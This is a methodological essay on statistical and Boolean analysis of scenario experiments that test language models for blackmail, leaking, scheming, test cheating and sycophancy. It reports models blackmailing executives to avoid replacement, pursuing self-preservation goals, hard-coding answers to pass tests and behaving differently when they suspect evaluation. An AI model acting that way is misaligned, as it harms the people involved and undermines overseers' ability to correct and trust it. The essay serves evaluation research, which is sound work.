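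Boolean notation is much shorter than a regression equation when there are many alternatives. The formula A\*B + C\*D + E\*F has three parts, but the equivalent equation has seven terms, including a product of all six factors. An analyst who found a large six-way interaction would have trouble seeing that it came from three separate pairs.

### Who chooses the interactions

Grofman and Schneider (2009), in *An Introduction to Crisp Set QCA*, ran regression and QCA on the 16 rich democracies that Hug later used to test QCA. The QCA formula is again P\*U\*C + U\*C\*S, which means strong unions and corporatism combined with a strong left party or a homogeneous population. It covers seven of the nine generous welfare states and no other country.

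A logistic regression on the four factors classifies 15 of the 16 countries correctly, one more than the QCA formula, although none of its four weights is statistically significant. Its only error is Switzerland, which it predicts to have a generous welfare state. A regression on corporatism alone does equally well. Grofman and Schneider still prefer the QCA formula, because a single false positive means a combination isn't strictly sufficient. Logistic regression treats false positives and false negatives alike.

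When they added the products P×U×C and U×C×S to the regression, its predictions matched QCA's exactly. They argue that nobody would have known to include those products without running QCA first. They also warn that significance tests mean little for terms chosen by searching the same data, and that researchers almost never use even three-way interactions because the coefficients are so hard to interpret.

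These are good reasons to use a Boolean search when only 7 of 16 combinations have cases, since a saturated regression is then impossible. But the difference between the two results also depends on the thresholds chosen for CNA. Corporatism alone has a consistency of .90 and a coverage of 1, so CNA with both thresholds at .90 would return the same single factor as the regression.

In a complete grid, an analyst can fit all the interactions without first choosing among them. If there are too many to interpret, the analyst can split the runs as described earlier and search with either method.

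### Interactions depend on the scale

Two factors interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, so an interaction depends on the scale used to measure those effects. Most researchers analyze yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, which adds effects on the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The next table shows the interaction between the two motives on three scales, using only the cells with leverage. Each interaction is the value for both motives, minus the values for each alone, plus the value for neither.

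| Scale | Neither | Goal conflict | Threat | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate, p | .04 | .70 | .75 | .92 | −.49 |
| Log odds | −3.18 | .85 | 1.10 | 2.44 | −2.68 |
| −ln(1 − p) | .04 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 2.53 | −.02 |

The interaction almost vanishes on the third scale, the complementary log. When routes to blackmail are independent, their probabilities of failing multiply, so the logarithms of those probabilities add. On this scale, the saturated equation for the whole grid has coefficients of 1.15 for G×L and 1.33 for T×L, and no other coefficient is larger than .04. The regression therefore nearly matches the Boolean formula, with addition in place of "or".

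*A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* (2020) describes a result by Lee that lets researchers test for joint causes with the product term on this scale. The test assumes that the hidden triggers of different routes don't arrive at the same moment. On a scenario grid, the corresponding assumption is that routes fail independently.

The scale can't represent a cell where every run shows the misbehavior, because ln(0) is infinite. Estimates are also imprecise when rates are high. For example, the three-way coefficient of −.02 has a standard error of about .4 because only 8 runs in cell 111 ended without blackmail.

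The choice of scale can reverse the conclusion when misbehavior is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs with neither of two features, 10 percent with either one alone and 30 percent with both. If the features acted through independent routes, the rate with both would be 18 percent, so they do more together than their separate effects would predict. The interaction is +.11 on the rate scale but −1.05 on the log-odds scale. A researcher who looked only at the logistic coefficient would report that the features weaken each other.

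### Cells where nothing happens

Logistic regression has a further problem with cell 000, where the AI model never blackmailed in 100 runs. The log odds of a zero rate are minus infinity, and the saturated regression has to fit that value. Statisticians call this separation, because some combination of factors predicts the outcome perfectly.

The software keeps lowering its estimate for cell 000 until it reaches a built-in limit. If it stopped at −20, the coefficients would be about −11 for G×L, −12 for T×L and +12 for G×T×L. These coefficients would seem to show that leverage blocks each motive and that blackmail requires all three features. The predicted rates would still be correct, but the coefficients would depend almost entirely on where the software stopped.

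Firth's correction solves this by adding a penalty that keeps the estimates finite. In a saturated model, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a run with blackmail and half a run without it to every cell. For the invented grid, the coefficients become 2.8 for G×L, 2.5 for T×L and −1.8 for G×T×L.

These have sensible signs, but the coefficient for G×L has a standard error of about 1.7, so the data don't rule out a negative value. On the rate scale, the same interaction is .65 with a standard error of .05. The two scales differ because a true rate of .01 rather than .0001 in cell 000 would barely change the rates but would greatly change the log odds. An analyst who wants to know whether features produce misbehavior together should therefore look at differences in rates as well.

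Cells with a rate of zero are the easiest for QCA to code, but it has difficulty with intermediate rates, which logistic regression handles well.

### Testing whether features are needed together

Epidemiologists have developed tests that connect the rates directly to conjunctive causes. The tests are based on the sufficient-component cause model, in which each disease mechanism needs several components. VanderWeele and Robins derived the tests for two factors in work related to their 2009 paper, *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs*, which relates this approach to Mackie's INUS conditions. *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) extends the tests to any number of factors.

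If the blackmail rate with both goal conflict and leverage is higher than the sum of the rates with each alone, then there must be some runs in which the model would blackmail with both features but not with either one alone. This is called a sufficient-cause interaction. If there were no such runs, every run that led to blackmail with both features would also lead to it with at least one of them alone, so the rate with both could not exceed the sum.

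The test for three factors takes the misbehavior rate with all three present and subtracts the sum of the three rates measured with a different factor removed each time. A difference above zero is evidence that some runs misbehave only when all three factors are present.

| Combination | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G and L, without the threat | .70 − .01 − .04 | .65 |
| T and L, without the goal conflict | .75 − .02 − .04 | .69 |
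| G and T, without leverage | .03 − .01 − .02 | .00 |
| G, T and L | .92 − .03 − .70 − .75 | −.56 |

The first two results are far above zero, with standard errors of about .05. They support both pairs in G\*L + T\*L without a cut-off. The two motives also fail as a pair when leverage is present, where the result is .92 − .70 − .75 = −.53.

VanderWeele and Richardson show that also subtracting the rate with neither feature gives a minimum for the share of cases that need both. That rate is zero here, so the result stays .65. In the scenario without a threat, at least 65 percent of runs would therefore lead to blackmail if goal conflict and leverage were both present, but not if either were missing.

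Failing the test doesn't show that a joint cause is absent. The three-way test could not have succeeded in this grid, because even a rate of 1.00 in cell 111 would be less than .03 + .70 + .75. If neither motive ever prevents blackmail, up to 17 percent of runs could need all three features, because adding the goal conflict to the threat and leverage raises the rate by 17 points. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* (2017) explains why the data cannot settle such questions. Two factors allow nine classes of sufficient cause, but a two-factor experiment measures only four rates.

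A pass shows that some sufficient cause contains both goal conflict and leverage, but that cause could also require the threat to be absent. If we assume that the threat never prevents blackmail, we can conclude that goal conflict and leverage are enough by themselves in some runs.

### The assumptions behind the tests

The tests assume that nothing confounds the factors with the outcome, which an experimenter can ensure by setting the factors. They also assume that the features of one run don't affect another. This holds if every run starts fresh, but not if several agents share a chat.

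VanderWeele and Richardson also assume that each individual has a definite outcome under every combination. For a language model, a run with a given seed would have a fixed answer in all eight cells. *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) extends the framework to individuals whose outcomes are probabilistic. It uses the random variables described earlier, which determine whether a combination produces the outcome on a particular occasion.

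The argument for pairs still works in this version. If no sufficient combination contains both goal conflict and leverage, every combination that can produce blackmail in cell 101 is also present in cell 100 or cell 001. The rate in cell 101 then can't exceed the sum of the rates in those two cells, as long as each random variable has the same distribution in every cell. This version doesn't assume that a seed behaves the same way under different prompts, so it suits language models better.

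Researchers can use a more sensitive test if they assume monotonicity, meaning that no factor prevents the outcome in any individual. For two factors, they add back the outcome rate when neither is present, which turns the test into the ordinary interaction on the rate scale. For three factors, they can add back two of the three rates with only one factor present. In the invented grid, this raises the three-way result only from −.56 to −.50.

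In other data, the conclusion depends on the monotonicity assumption. VanderWeele and Richardson use a study of bladder cancer with three factors (smoking and two gene variants). Compared with people who have none of the three, the odds ratio for cancer is 6.3 with all three factors, and 2.6, 3.4 and 1.3 for the three possible pairs. If we treat these odds ratios as relative risks, the basic test gives 6.3 − 7.3 = −1.0. If we assume monotonicity, we can add back 2.8 for smoking and 1.1 for one variant, and the result becomes 2.9. So whether these data support a three-way cause depends on whether smoking and the variants ever protect anyone, and the sampling error is large in either case.

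Monotonicity is hard to defend for a language model, since an added motive can also make a scenario look like an evaluation. The basic test is safer because it doesn't assume monotonicity, and the two pairs in the invented grid pass it easily.

Even with monotonicity, a positive three-way coefficient isn't enough to establish a three-way conjunction. If a model blackmails whenever it has at least one of three motives, each motive is sufficient on its own, but the equation still has a three-way coefficient of +1. VanderWeele and Richardson show that this coefficient has to exceed the smallest of the three single-factor coefficients. Those are also 1 here, so this case correctly fails the test.

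The same approach works for combinations of safeguards if the outcome is the absence of the event, which is how *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* (2024) applies it to treatments. Suppose a company whose model has leverage can resolve the goal conflict, withdraw the threat, or do both. The model refrains from blackmail in 30 percent of runs if the company only withdraws the threat, 25 percent if it only resolves the goal conflict, and 96 percent if it does both. The basic test gives .96 − .30 − .25 = .41, so in many runs the company needs both safeguards to prevent blackmail. This agrees with QCA's formula for the absence of blackmail, l + g\*t. The negative interaction between the motives is therefore also a positive interaction between the safeguards.

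### Four kinds of pressure in one prompt

*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a complete grid to study manipulative prompts. A system instruction told the model either to put accuracy first or to please the user. The user's message could contain any combination of four kinds of pressure: orders to obey, insults, approval that depended on the answer, and a demand to ignore facts that contradict the user. This gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 cells.

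The study tested six models on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. It measured whether the answer was correct and whether the model gave in when the user suggested a wrong answer. Another language model judged the second outcome.

The instruction to please the user reduced correct answers in all six models and increased giving in, although the increase wasn't significant for Qwen3-Max. The demand to ignore facts had the largest effect of the four pressures in most models. For GPT-5, its coefficient for giving in was 2.34. Because the factors take the values −1 and +1, adding the demand raises the log odds by twice the coefficient, which multiplies the odds of giving in by about 109.

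The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show why interactions matter. The demand to ignore facts had no significant average effect on whether the model gave in. But the coefficients imply that the demand multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.6 when the instruction favored accuracy, and by about 0.4 when it favored pleasing the user. These effects nearly cancel, much as in the flow example, and An and colleagues detected them because their regression included a term for this interaction.

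An and colleagues' equation includes an interaction between the system instruction and each pressure, but none between two pressures. It has 10 coefficients, although the grid could support 32. If insults and orders affected a model only in combination, the equation would give each a separate effect and wouldn't show that both were needed. The paper describes some models as nearly additive, but this applies only to how the pressures combine with the instruction. The grid already contains every cell needed to test the pressures for conjunctive causes, so the test wouldn't require new runs.

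### Agents that always or never cheat

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, studied whether AI agents cheat more when a teammate admits to cheating. They put 1,260 agents from seven models into 420 teams of three. Each agent had a coding task with five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so an honest solution couldn't pass them all. A scripted fourth teammate said it had cheated, said it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent. Half the teams also learned that a human auditor would review their chat.

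| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| All models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

The regression had a separate term for each model, and three models always or never cheated, so ordinary logistic regression would have diverged. Ozer and colleagues used Firth's correction, as they had preregistered. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole teams, because teammates could read each other's messages.

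Compared with silence, a cheating teammate multiplied the odds of cheating by 1.96 (95 percent interval 1.08 to 4.46), and an honest teammate multiplied them by 0.35 (0.17 to 0.60). The overall cheating rate was 62.9 percent with silence, 66.2 percent with a cheating teammate and 55.7 percent with an honest one. The effects look much larger as odds ratios because models whose behavior never varies add nothing to the odds ratios but shrink the differences between the overall rates.

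After the teammate's admission, 13.7 percent of the agents that cheated described cheating as normal, compared with 3.4 percent after silence. The instructions forbade agents from discussing their tasks, but they did so in 6.3 percent of cases when told about the auditor and 3.2 percent when not told.

The odds ratio of 1.96 is an average over AI models that responded very differently to the admission. DeepSeek cheated 20 percentage points more often after it, whereas Kimi cheated slightly less often. Timing may explain part of this difference. The logs show that in 86 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, the agent had written the forbidden answer into its code before the teammate posted anything. Ozer and colleagues conclude that a teammate matters only when an agent hasn't yet decided what to do. This is a conjunctive claim, but it comes from an exploratory analysis rather than from a term in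 their regression.

In a Boolean analysis with a cut-off of 50 percent, the two Claude models never count as cheating, and the other models always do, except DeepSeek when its teammate is honest. This formula identifies a combination that the average odds ratio hides, but it leaves out DeepSeek's rise from 78.3 to 98.3 percent because both rates are above the cut-off. The exception is also uncertain. DeepSeek's rate of 45 percent comes from 60 agents, and its Wilson interval of roughly 33 to 58 percent includes the cut-off, even before we allow for agents influencing their teammates.

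### Effect sizes and groupings

Averages can't always show which factors work together, however precisely we measure them. One example is the Shapley value, which researchers often use to explain machine-learning predictions. It is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which we could add the features. For the full blackmail scenario, the values are .55 for leverage, .20 for the threat and .17 for the goal conflict, which add up to the scenario's rate of .92.

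A different model could have the same values without any conjunctive cause. It would blackmail in 55 percent of runs with leverage alone, 20 percent with the threat alone and 17 percent with the goal conflict alone, and these effects would add up. Removing leverage would leave a blackmail rate of 37 percent, compared with 3 percent in the invented grid. For this reason, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, prefer to report minimal sets of features that are sufficient for a prediction.

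Their method searches much like the first phase of CNA, but it can also require a binomial test to show that the true rate is above the threshold. For the invented grid with a threshold of .75, G\*L has a p-value of about .03 and T\*L has one below .01, so both pairs pass at the usual .05 level.

This adds a measure of uncertainty to the grouping, but it still shows only whether a combination reaches the threshold. A safety researcher deciding whether to remove the compromising email also needs to know how much that would help. In the full scenario, removing the email lowers the blackmail rate by 89 percentage points (95 percent interval about 83 to 95). That estimate is a difference in rates, and a saturated regression on the rate scale gives the same figure.

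## What published scenario experiments on language models can support

No published study seems to apply QCA or CNA to the misbehavior of language models, but several research groups have published scenario experiments with enough cells to be read as truth tables. The formulas and tests below come from a new analysis of the rates in those experiments, not from the original researchers.

### Blackmail, leaks and the word "sufficient"

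The invented grid resembles a real experiment from 2025. Anthropic had 16 models act as an email assistant at a fictional company. In the blackmail scenario, the model learns from the company's emails that an executive is having an affair. The experimenters varied two motives. One was a goal conflict (G), in which the model had instructions to serve American interests while the company was turning to a more global strategy. The other was a threat (T), in which the executive was about to replace the model that day. Each rate comes from 100 runs, and no model blackmailed anyone when both motives were absent.

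The main report gives blackmail rates for the threat alone and for both motives together, but not for the goal conflict alone, so we can treat that condition as a missing cell. The last column below shows what the rate in that cell would be if each motive could lead to blackmail independently of the other.

| Model | Threat only | Both motives | Formula at a cut-off of .5 | Goal conflict only, if independent |
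|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | .86 | .96 | T | .71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .66 | .79 | T | .38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .25 | .79 | G\*T or G | .72 |
| GPT-4.1 | about 0 | .80 | G\*T or G | .80 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | .01 | .10 | none | .09 |
| Mean of all 16 models | .33 | .62 | G\*T or G | |

For GPT-4.1, QCA's complex solution is G\*T and its parsimonious solution is G. The threat would be irrelevant if GPT-4.1 also blackmailed in about 80 percent of runs with the goal conflict alone, but the two motives would form a conjunctive cause if it never blackmailed in those runs. The mean of all 16 models has the same two solutions, even though the threat alone was enough for six of them at this cut-off.

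Anthropic describes the two motives as "sufficient to trigger the misaligned behavior", meaning that each led to some misbehavior without the other. This is a much weaker claim than sufficiency in set theory. The evidence for the goal conflict comes from a different scenario, in which a competitor asks the model for confidential blueprints. The next table shows how many of the 16 models meet increasingly strict standards.

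| Misbehavior rate | Threat only, blackmail | Goal conflict only, leak | Both motives, blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| At least .50 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| At least .75 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| At least .80 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

By QCA's usual consistency standard of .80, the threat was sufficient for blackmail in only one model, Claude Opus 4. There is still good evidence for the weaker claim that the threat made a difference to blackmail and the goal conflict made a difference to leaking, because the control versions of both scenarios produced only one case of misbehavior, a leak by Llama 4 Maverick.

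These results don't show equifinality, because the two motives led to different outcomes. The models' behavior also varied by outcome. Qwen3-235B blackmailed in only 9 percent of runs with both motives, but leaked the blueprints in 76 percent of runs with the goal conflict alone. An analyst who coded both harms as "misbehavior" would combine two truth tables, each with its own gaps.

### What the letters stand for

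G and T each cover more than one condition in this experiment. To remove the goal conflict, the experimenters took out the model's assigned goal, the company's change of direction and the replacement model's opposing agenda. To remove the threat, they added emails stating that the model would not be replaced. The threat also came with a same-day deadline, so we can't tell whether it would have worked without the deadline.

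The content of the goal mattered too. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on the leak scenario, without any threat, using eight goals that each conflicted with the fictional company's plans. The model leaked in 84 percent of runs with a goal about individual autonomy, 57 percent with a goal about American interests and 2 percent with a goal of putting ethical principles first. With a cut-off of .5, three of the eight goals are sufficient for leaking. The average rate is 35 percent, so an analyst who pooled the goals would conclude that a goal conflict is not sufficient. It would be better here to treat the goal as a multi-value factor.

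Leverage can't appear in a formula for the blackmail scenario, because every version includes the affair. The experimenters also closed off the alternatives to blackmail, for example by implying that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind and that the board was out of reach. These conditions belong to the causal field, the background that all the cases share. A formula from this experiment is therefore not evidence of how a model would behave if it had a better way to reach its goal.

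In a separate test, the experimenters asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation before acting. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed in 55.1 percent of those where it said the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it said it was in an evaluation. The experimenters didn't assign this belief, so it can't serve as a third factor like G and T.

These rates describe older models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Later tests covered 22 models, three harms (blackmail, leaking and letting the executive die) and five versions of the instructions. The newest Claude and GPT models misbehaved in at most 1 percent of runs, even when the instructions allowed every strategy. DeepSeek V3.2 misbehaved in at least 94 percent of runs for each harm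 under the standard instructions. If a model's rate stays close to 0 across all cells, or close to 1 across all cells, QCA and CNA have no variation to explain.

### A conjunctive cause with a low rate

*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a replication of the blackmail experiment with smaller models, reports rates for all four cells, each again from 100 runs.

| Model | Neither | Goal conflict only | Threat only | Both |
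|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | .00 | .00 | .01 | .28 |
| Ministral 8B | .00 | .00 | .00 | .18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .00 | .00 | .00 | .03 |

This is strong evidence of a conjunctive cause for Gemma and Ministral. If each motive led to blackmail independently, Gemma would blackmail in about 1 percent of runs with both motives, rather than the observed 28 percent. The test for a sufficient-cause interaction gives .28 − .00 − .01 = .27 for Gemma (standard error about .05) and .18 for Ministral (standard error about .04).

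QCA and CNA would both miss this cause at their usual thresholds, just as they would miss the cause in the invented model that blackmails in 30 percent of runs. With the prevalence-adjusted measures and both thresholds at .75, CNA returns G\*T for all three models, and the adjusted consistency for Gemma is .83.

The result for Llama rests on only three runs with blackmail. If we randomly shuffled runs between the group with the threat alone and the group with both motives, all three would end up in the second group about 12 percent of the time. CNA still gives this formula an adjusted consistency of .80, almost as high as Gemma's.

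The replication also tested different instructions. Under the standard instructions, the blackmail rate was 28 percent for Gemma and 18 percent for Ministral. Telling the models not to jeopardize human safety, among other rules, lowered the rates to 15 and 8 percent, respectively. Telling them that all strategies were acceptable raised the rates to 61 and 68 percent.

All of these instruction tests included both motives, so we don't know whether permission would make the threat sufficient on its own or has an effect only when both motives are present. A complete grid would have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cells per model, and the experimenters ran six of them for Gemma and Ministral. The whole study cost about $18 to run and grade, so running the remaining cells would cost very little.

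### Goals and pressure in 400 scenarios

Ruan and colleagues tested every combination of two factors across 400 scenarios and five models. In each scenario, an agent has a harmless short-term task and a set of tools. The first factor is a long-term goal that conflicts with the task, such as keeping itself in use. The second is pressure, such as a warning that the agent will be replaced if it fails.

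| Long-term goal | Pressure | Scheming rate |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | .22 to .32, depending on the model |
| no | yes | .02 to .08 higher |
| yes | no | .74 to .81 |
| yes | yes | little further change |

A cut-off of .5 gives a one-factor formula in which the long-term goal is sufficient for scheming and pressure is irrelevant. Any cut-off between about .40, the highest rate without a goal, and .74, the lowest rate with one, gives the same formula. With a cut-off of .2, every cell gets a 1, so there is no variation to explain.

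A cut-off of .75 would be too close to the rate for o1, which schemed in 74.43 percent of runs with the goal alone. If adding pressure raised that rate to just 75 percent, the QCA result would be that both the goal and pressure are required for o1 to scheme.

Ruan and colleagues chose the scenarios behind these rates by running each candidate with a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it, and keeping it only if at least one of four models schemed. Three of those four models are also among the five in the main experiment, so the high rates with a goal partly reflect how the scenarios were chosen. The researchers point out that these rates don't estimate how common scheming is in actual use.

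The validation of the judge raises a different concern. Compared with human labels, the judge had an accuracy of 83.03 percent, a precision of 83.03 percent and a recall of 100 percent. Precision is the share of flagged runs that people also labeled as scheming, and recall is another word for sensitivity. With a recall of 100 percent, the two other figures are

accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all runs

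precision = true positives / (all runs − true negatives)

Because the judge also raised false alarms, these can be equal only if there were no true negatives. The judge must have flagged every run in the validation, including the 17 percent that people considered harmless.

If that was a random sample of runs, the judge's specificity in it was zero. But in the main experiment the judge passed at least 68 percent of runs with neither factor, so a random sample of all runs should have included some that it passed. The validation may have included only flagged runs, in which case the judge's specificity is unknown. The researchers labeled 250 runs, but no whole number out of 250 gives 83.03 percent, so the figures seem to come from a different number of runs.

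False positives from the judge matter most for the cell with neither a goal nor pressure. Ruan and colleagues interpret its rate of 22 to 32 percent as evidence that scheming can emerge without either factor. But a judge that wrongly flags that share of harmless runs would record the same rate even if the models never schemed in that cell.

Judge error is a less plausible explanation for the effect of the goal. Suppose the judge catches all scheming and has a specificity of .68 in every cell. The corrected rate for o1 with a goal is then (.744 + .68 − 1)/.68 = .62, which is still above the .5 cut-off. The judge would have to flag about half of all harmless runs with a goal before o1's true rate fell below .5. Its false-alarm rate in those cells could plausibly be somewhat higher than the assumed .32, because it reads the agent's instructions and looks for signs that the agent is pursuing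 a long-term goal. Human labels for runs from all four cells would show whether the rate is high enough to change the result.

### The same instruction with opposite effects

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one factor at a time in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* and reached contradictory conclusions as a result. Their agents faced 16 dilemmas in coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance, and could end each with a compliant or a harmful action. The outcome was the share of runs that ended with the harmful action.

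The researchers tested the factors in two experiments on Qwen3-235B, each of which changed one feature of a baseline at a time. In the main experiment's baseline, the simulated environment gave strong warnings about harmful actions but still carried them out. In the preliminary experiment's baseline, the environment blocked them. The table shows how much each change altered the misbehavior rate, in percentage points.

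| Change from the baseline | Environment warns | Environment refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian instruction | +28.4 | −22.9 |
| Virtue instruction | +22.6 | −9.8 |
| Rule-based instruction | −4.7 | −7.8 |
| Low stakes | +17.9 | −11.3 |
| Implicit goal | −26.1 | −18.0 |
| Agent is responsible | −12.7 | −16.9 |
| User is responsible | +6.6 | +8.5 |

A researcher who ran only the main experiment would advise developers never to give an agent utilitarian instructions, but one who ran only the preliminary experiment would recommend them as the most effective safeguard in the table. Testing the instructions under both kinds of feedback could have prevented both errors.

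Wang and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the reversal. An agent that weighs costs and benefits may decide to comply under strict feedback but use the same reasoning to justify breaking a rule under permissive feedback. That is plausible, but the two experiments' results also differ in cells that should be identical.

| Feedback | Instruction | Main experiment | Preliminary experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
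| Warns | none | .703 | .908 |
| Warns | utilitarian | .987 | not run |
| Refuses | none | .641 | .797 |
| Refuses | utilitarian | not run | .568 |

Without the utilitarian instruction, the rates differ between the experiments by 21 points when the environment warns and by 16 when it refuses. If each cell had 400 runs, as in the study's comparison of models, the standard error of these differences would be only about 3 points. Something else probably changed, even though the researchers describe the model and scenarios as the same.

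This makes a Boolean analysis of the combined data unreliable. Let U stand for the utilitarian instruction and R for refusal by the environment. Suppose we use a cut-off of .75 and fill any cell missing from one experiment with the rate from the other. The main experiment's rates for the two disputed cells then give the formula U\*r, meaning the agent misbehaves only when it has the utilitarian instruction and the environment merely warns. The preliminary experiment's rates give u + r, meaning the agent misbehaves unless it has the instruction and the environment refuses.

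The instruction's effect changes from −22.9 to +28.4 points, a swing much larger than the disagreement between the experiments. The instruction therefore probably interacts with something, but that could be the unknown difference between the experiments rather than the feedback. Each experiment is missing only one of the four cells, so running the two missing cells would show whether the reversal also occurs within a single experiment.

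The factors also need careful interpretation. The utilitarian instruction was to maximize overall welfare even if this required "flexibility in rule enforcement", so its effect may come from the permission to bend rules. The virtue instruction listed obedience among the virtues. The outcome also changes meaning when the environment blocks a harmful action, because the action is then only an attempt.

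### Many requests, many formulas

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) provide the most complete grid in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They studied whether a model calls a tool to open a web page when a user asks for help with something harmful. They divided each of 147 requests into three parts: a harmful topic (A), a harmful operation (B), such as explaining how to produce something, and a phrase asking for detail (C). They then tested all eight combinations of keeping or changing these parts, replacing the topic or operation with neutral wording and removing the phrase asking for detail. The table shows how often some of the models called the tool.

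| Harmful parts present | Granite 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mean of seven open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | .98 | .07 | 1.00 | .93 | .86 |
| A | .97 | .09 | .98 | .85 | .85 |
| C | .96 | .04 | .99 | .80 | .83 |
| A and C | .96 | .05 | .98 | .81 | .82 |
| B | .76 | .21 | .89 | .36 | .74 |
| B and C | .73 | .14 | .90 | .35 | .71 |
| A and B | .70 | .14 | .78 | .38 | .66 |
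| A, B and C | .27 | .00 | .47 | .26 | .49 |

A model should call the tool when nothing in the request is harmful, so it makes more sense to ask what leads a model to withhold the call. Nawal and colleagues report that, averaged across the seven open models, the effect was 19 percentage points for the operation, 8 for the topic and 7 for the request for detail.

These averages don't show how strongly the harmful parts interact. In GPT-4.1, adding the harmful topic lowers the rate of tool calls by 14 points on average, but the drop is 2 points if the topic is the only harmful part, 1 point if there is also a request for detail, 11 points if there is also a harmful operation, and 43 points if there are both.

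If we code a cell 1 when a model withholds the call in more than half of the requests, the average across the open models gives the formula A\*B\*C, which is also correct for Granite, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B individually. Three other open models don't reach the cut-off in any cell, and Mistral 7B reaches it in every cell because it rarely calls the tool. The group result depends on Mistral, even though Mistral barely responds to the factors. Without it, the average rate of tool calls for the full request rises from .49 to .57, so that cell is no longer coded 1 and the formula disappears.

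Averaging over requests creates a similar problem within a single model. The open models ran at a temperature of 0, with one decision per request in each cell. Granite's rate of .27 for the full request therefore means that it called the tool for 40 of the 147 requests, not that it had a 27 percent chance of calling the tool for any given request.

These counts show that different requests follow different formulas. Granite withheld the call for 44 requests when only the request for detail was missing, for 40 when only the topic was neutral, and for 6 when only the operation was neutral. Even if these were all different requests, they would account for only 90 of the 107. So for at least 17 requests, Granite withheld the call when all three parts were harmful but not when any one of them was missing or neutral. For 44 other requests, it withheld the call even without the request for detail.

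This calculation is VanderWeele and Richardson's basic test for three factors, applied to requests instead of individuals. If a harmful part never makes Granite more willing to call the tool, the minimum rises to 59 requests. The maximum is 107 − 44 = 63. So the pooled formula A\*B\*C describes about 60 requests, while for 36 others the harmful operation was enough without the other two parts.

Llama 3.2 3B has the same pooled formula, but the evidence for it is weaker. It withheld the call for 99 full requests, and for 65, 67 and 24 when one part was missing or neutral. The basic test gives 99 − 156 = −57, so these counts don't show that any request needed all three parts. Under the monotonicity assumption, at least 11 did.

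(The request for detail is also the least reliable factor. GPT-4o divided the requests and wrote the altered versions, and another model judged that it had correctly identified this part in only 72 percent of the requests it checked. When Nawal and colleagues limited the analysis to the 86 requests with no such doubts about any part, the average effects hardly changed.)

### What researchers need to publish

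This kind of analysis requires researchers to publish the result for every cell, including those where nothing happened. One more number in Anthropic's main report would settle the question about GPT-4.1. Regression coefficients can't replace the cell results unless the regression is saturated, and it wasn't in An and colleagues' study of manipulative prompts.

Readers also need the number of runs in each cell. Lynch and colleagues report 20 runs per model for each scenario, show confidence intervals and publish all the transcripts. They warn that 20 runs can show that a behavior recurs but are too few to rank models. Twenty runs are also too few for most truth tables. Misbehavior in 11 of 20 runs, for example, gives a Wilson interval of .34 to .74.

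Finally, researchers should report outcomes separately for each model and scenario, not just averages. The most useful format is a file with one row per run, listing the model, the scenario, the version of the text, the value of each factor and the outcome. If a judge assigned the outcome, the file should include the judge's label and any human label for the same run. The tool-call experiment, with 147 requests, eight cells and ten models, would need 11,760 rows and fit in an ordinary spreadsheet.
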